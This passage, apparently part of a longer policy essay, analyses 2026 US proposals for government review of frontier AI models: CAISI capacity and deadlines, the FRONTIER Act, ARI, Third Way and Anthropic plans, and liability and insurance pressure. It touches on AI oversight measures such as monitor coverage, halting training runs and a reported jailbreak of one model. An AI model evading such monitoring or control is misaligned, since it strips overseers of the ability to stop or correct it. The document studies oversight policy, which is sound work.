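The first big test came before the scheme existed, when OpenAI said on 26 June 2026 that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request (The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*). Only about 20 partners got access at first. Federal officials approved them one by one, according to a staff memo from Altman described in Engadget's *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*.

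The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman said the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director were involved. Quartz (2026) reported that the public release began on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

Nobody outside the process knew what would have happened if CAISI had needed longer. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy points out that three things were undefined: when the review period started, what would justify an extension, and what followed when time ran out. The order's 30 days come before a model goes to "other trusted partners", and the order also sets no limit on how long those partners can then have the model before its public release.

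OpenAI was formally free to release GPT-5.6 whenever it liked. But two weeks earlier, the government had used an export control order to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model, and the suspension lasted 19 days. After seeing this happen to a competitor, OpenAI would have had good reason to treat a government request as mandatory.

De Mooy wants a fixed maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This would stop officials from holding a model indefinitely without making a decision. OpenAI proposed a similar default in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could only recommend changes. If it missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model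 without penalty.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that such a rule is weakest when the reviewer is overloaded. Staff numbers therefore matter. CAISI's budget is $15m a year, according to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way. At the earlier figure of $7.5m for a team of six, that pays for two teams if CAISI does nothing else.

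Suppose each model keeps one team busy for the full 30 days, and developers submit one model a month on average, at random times. Both teams will be busy when about 20% of the models arrive, so those models are released without review. With three submissions a month, the share rises to 53%. Sexton wants a budget of at least $100m, which would pay for 13 teams that would almost never all be busy at once.

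A reviewer also needs spare capacity, which may look wasteful. With one submission a month, each of the two teams works only 40% of the time, yet a fifth of the models still escape review because submissions sometimes arrive close together. If a legislature cut one team, that share would rise to 50%. Submissions may not arrive at random, since a developer that expects a bad result could choose a crowded month. More funding may not add reviewers quickly. Khan thinks the main constraint is the cost of experts, whom the AI companies also want to hire.

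Whether developers should have to wait for a late review depends on how much damage a flawed model could do. Suppose a review needs two more weeks, the wait costs $50m, and 5% of models have a serious flaw. With the detection and false alarm rates from the break-even example, waiting is worthwhile only if a serious flaw would do more than about $2.7bn of damage. Automatic release is therefore reasonable for most models, but not for one that might help somebody build a biological weapon. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release, which could be limited to models that pose this kind of risk.

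### Who has to act to stop a model?

Under OpenAI's blueprint, nobody outside the company could stop a release. The company would have to publish CAISI's findings and its response, and it would remain liable for severe harm. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because publicity and lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe.

Other proposals would let the government step in during an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, licensed IVOs would check developers' safety claims and procedures. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But in the replay of the Hugging Face incident, the breach came a little over 30 hours after the first alert, so an IVO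 could have met the deadline and still reported too late to prevent it.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes putting government examiners in charge from the start. They would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which is all that the Illinois audit covers, and whether that framework meets a federal minimum. Private verifiers might later help with the first check, but the government would never delegate the second. In the final phase, two verifiers would examine each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government.

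ARI would also let senior officials halt training, internal use or release immediately. A halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This is a sensible limit on a dangerous power, but judges may struggle to apply it when the evidence is an ambiguous test of a model's intentions. Perhaps for that reason, ARI wants developers to commit in advance to conditions under which they would stop. If reviewers and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they settled the matter.

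Third Way prefers a compulsory review that a model must pass before public release, although any decision would be temporary and reversible where possible. Either CAISI or IVOs could do the vetting. Sexton criticises the FRONTIER Act for never requiring anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should be blocked.

In June 2026, Anthropic made a comparable proposal, which Khan likens to the way the US aviation regulator tests aircraft. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the government to have the power to block or deter dangerous deployments, with fines that are tied to worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. At least one independent evaluator would publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP from companies with more than $500m in AI revenue or more than $1bn in research spending.

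Five months later, Amodei (2026) extended the idea to training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, through a defined process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", quoted in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

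This comes closest to reviewing plans as well as models, but it would create much more work. If every model came up for review at the start of training, at first internal use and at release, one submission a month would become three, and two teams would miss 53% of those submissions.

Amodei's proposed speed limit would give reviewers some of the time they need. It would require a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next generation, and regulators could extend it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, which allows ten working days, just enough for the two-person plan review assumed earlier. The company has also delayed the start of its next pre-training run from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, and says it will wait longer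 if they are not good enough by then.

Under a licensing system, a developer couldn't start a training run without a licence, whereas under Amodei's plan a run can go ahead unless the government stops it. Altman suggested a licensing agency for the most capable AI to the US Senate in May 2023, but OpenAI now prefers common technical standards, without licences or compulsory approval before release. Licensing gives the most protection when the reviewer is slow or understaffed, because a run can't start until its review is finished. For the same reason, it would delay sound plans the longest.

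| Proposal | What it would review | What happens if a reviewer objects | What happens if nobody finishes the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Public release | The developer decides and publishes its answer | The model can go out |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety claims and procedures | The commerce secretary may suspend the model | Work continues |
| ARI's blueprint | Safety practices, internal use and release | Work stops during the dispute, or by emergency order | Work continues unless the developer's framework or an order stops it |
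| Third Way's vetting | Public release | The model stays unreleased | The memo leaves this open |
| Amodei's five principles | Start of training, internal use and release | The government may block it | Legislators would have to decide |
| Training licence | Start of training | The developer gets no licence | The run waits |

The proposals also differ on state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state rules on the same frontier risks. Khan warns that if Congress removes the state laws before CAISI has working tests, neither system will function for a while. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

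Congress may take up some of this in January 2027, when Democrats gain control of both chambers. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

Two other plans rely on agreement instead of a new American law. The industry intends to set up a standards body in 2027. It could settle what a complete safety case contains or how to measure a monitor's catch rate, definitions that auditors badly need. But developers would probably influence the standards they have to meet. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent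 checks. Governments would still need their own laws to bind developers to it.

### The case against compulsory review

The order against Fable 5 is good evidence that governments can misuse this power. It came after another company found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and reported it to officials. Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and faced no such order, and that the Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The administration never explained why it lifted the restrictions. Altman made a related complaint about the testing of GPT-5.6: "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

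But the administration did all this without a review law. A statute that required published thresholds, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would probably leave less room for favouritism, though a politically appointed official could still apply it selectively. Having private verifiers do the reviews adds some distance from politics, but creates conflicts of interest because the developer pays them.

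Delay is a serious objection because developers release models every few months, while government agencies can take years to make a decision. A slow review also delays access to useful tools, including those for defending computer systems. OpenAI made this point when it said that government-controlled access should not become the long-term default. Still, the public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, only two days longer than OpenAI halted its own training that September. Deadlines can keep reviews short if the reviewer has enough staff.

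Some opponents fear that delay would let China catch up. Amodei replies that export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centres and better security for model weights can protect the American lead while developers go more slowly. If these measures work less well than he expects, compulsory review would put more of that lead at risk than he suggests.

Compulsory review would also put several companies' secrets in one place, so a foreign government that broke into the reviewing agency might learn about every frontier training method at once. Reviewing on the developer's premises would reduce this risk, and ARI's proposal would keep quarterly filings confidential. Khan also expects a good public evaluator will have to hire from the AI companies and some staff will go back, so she calls for cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest rules.

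Fixed costs take a larger share of revenue from small companies. Lawfare reports that startups reject the claim that a $500m revenue threshold spares them. At $3m per review, the figure from the break-even example, 12 reviews a year would cost a company at that threshold about 7% of its revenue, but a company with revenue of $20bn less than 0.2%. Legislators could reduce the gap by funding reviews through a levy based on company size. ARI's rules would apply only to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100m on training in a year, which would exclude most startups.

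The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can yet measure some of the things these laws would regulate. Khan notes that no accepted test exists for loss of control or for progress towards AI that improves itself. Defining terms can also take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

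This is a strong argument against a pass mark for models, but a weaker one against reviewing plans. A reviewer can check whether monitors cover every workload, or whether weekend staff can stop a run, without a theory of machine intentions. A first law could therefore require outside review of these arrangements and reserve the power to block for clear failures. thezvi doubts that even this would restrain a company that wanted to game it. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. A reviewer with access to staff and live systems would be more likely to notice such a difference than an official reading the filed version.

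Some companies object more to different rules in every state than to audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two laws, arguing that they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). OpenAI supported both laws and called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability.

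### Pressure without a mandate

Liability can give developers a reason to pay for reviews that no law requires. In the earlier example, a review is worth about $12m to society but leaves the developer about $6m worse off, because the developer bears only $100m of a $1bn loss. If courts made it pay for the full loss, the developer would gain the $12m itself. The review pays for itself once the developer expects to bear about 39% of the loss, or $390m.

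Most liability law depends on fault, so a developer that took reasonable care may owe nothing. Amodei supports fault-based liability, but he says complying with AI regulation should not be enough to protect a company. If an outside review found a developer's monitoring inadequate and the developer ignored it, the report would be very damaging evidence in court. This risk should make companies take findings more seriously, although some may decide it's safer not to ask for a review.

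Under one of California's new laws, a voluntary audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm. This could make such audits common, but the benefit should depend on how the company responded to the findings. Otherwise, companies would have reason to hire the cheapest lenient auditor for legal protection.

Insurers would have a direct interest in accurate reviews, but only up to the limit of the policy. If 5% of plans are flawed, the example review lowers the chance of an accident by two percentage points. This saves the insurer an average of $2m on a $100m policy, which is the most it should take off the premium. The review and its false alarms cost nearly $8m, so the policy would have to cover about $390m before the discount covered that cost. An insurer may be reluctant to offer that much while nobody knows the error rate. Compulsory insurance with a high minimum would help, but it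 would also be a mandate.

Large customers can ask for reviews in their contracts. De Mooy notes that universities, hospitals and banks lost access to Anthropic's models without warning in the summer of 2026. A bank that depends on one developer might reasonably want proof that an accident or a government order won't cut it off again. But customers mostly care about the product they use, so they have little reason to pay for a review of a research model that stays inside the company.

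Investors may care more, since an accident in training can halt the whole business. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares safety disclosures with companies' financial accounts. People trust the income that Walmart reports because auditors check it, and a law that required the figure without an audit would do little for them. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Shareholders could press the two companies for audited safety reports, but shareholders would still weigh only the company's own losses.

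Job candidates have some influence too, because AI researchers are scarce. Amodei writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. thezvi likes this but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them to fit in. A researcher who wants to encourage outside review could ask, before joining a company, who last reviewed one of its training plans and what the company changed as a result.
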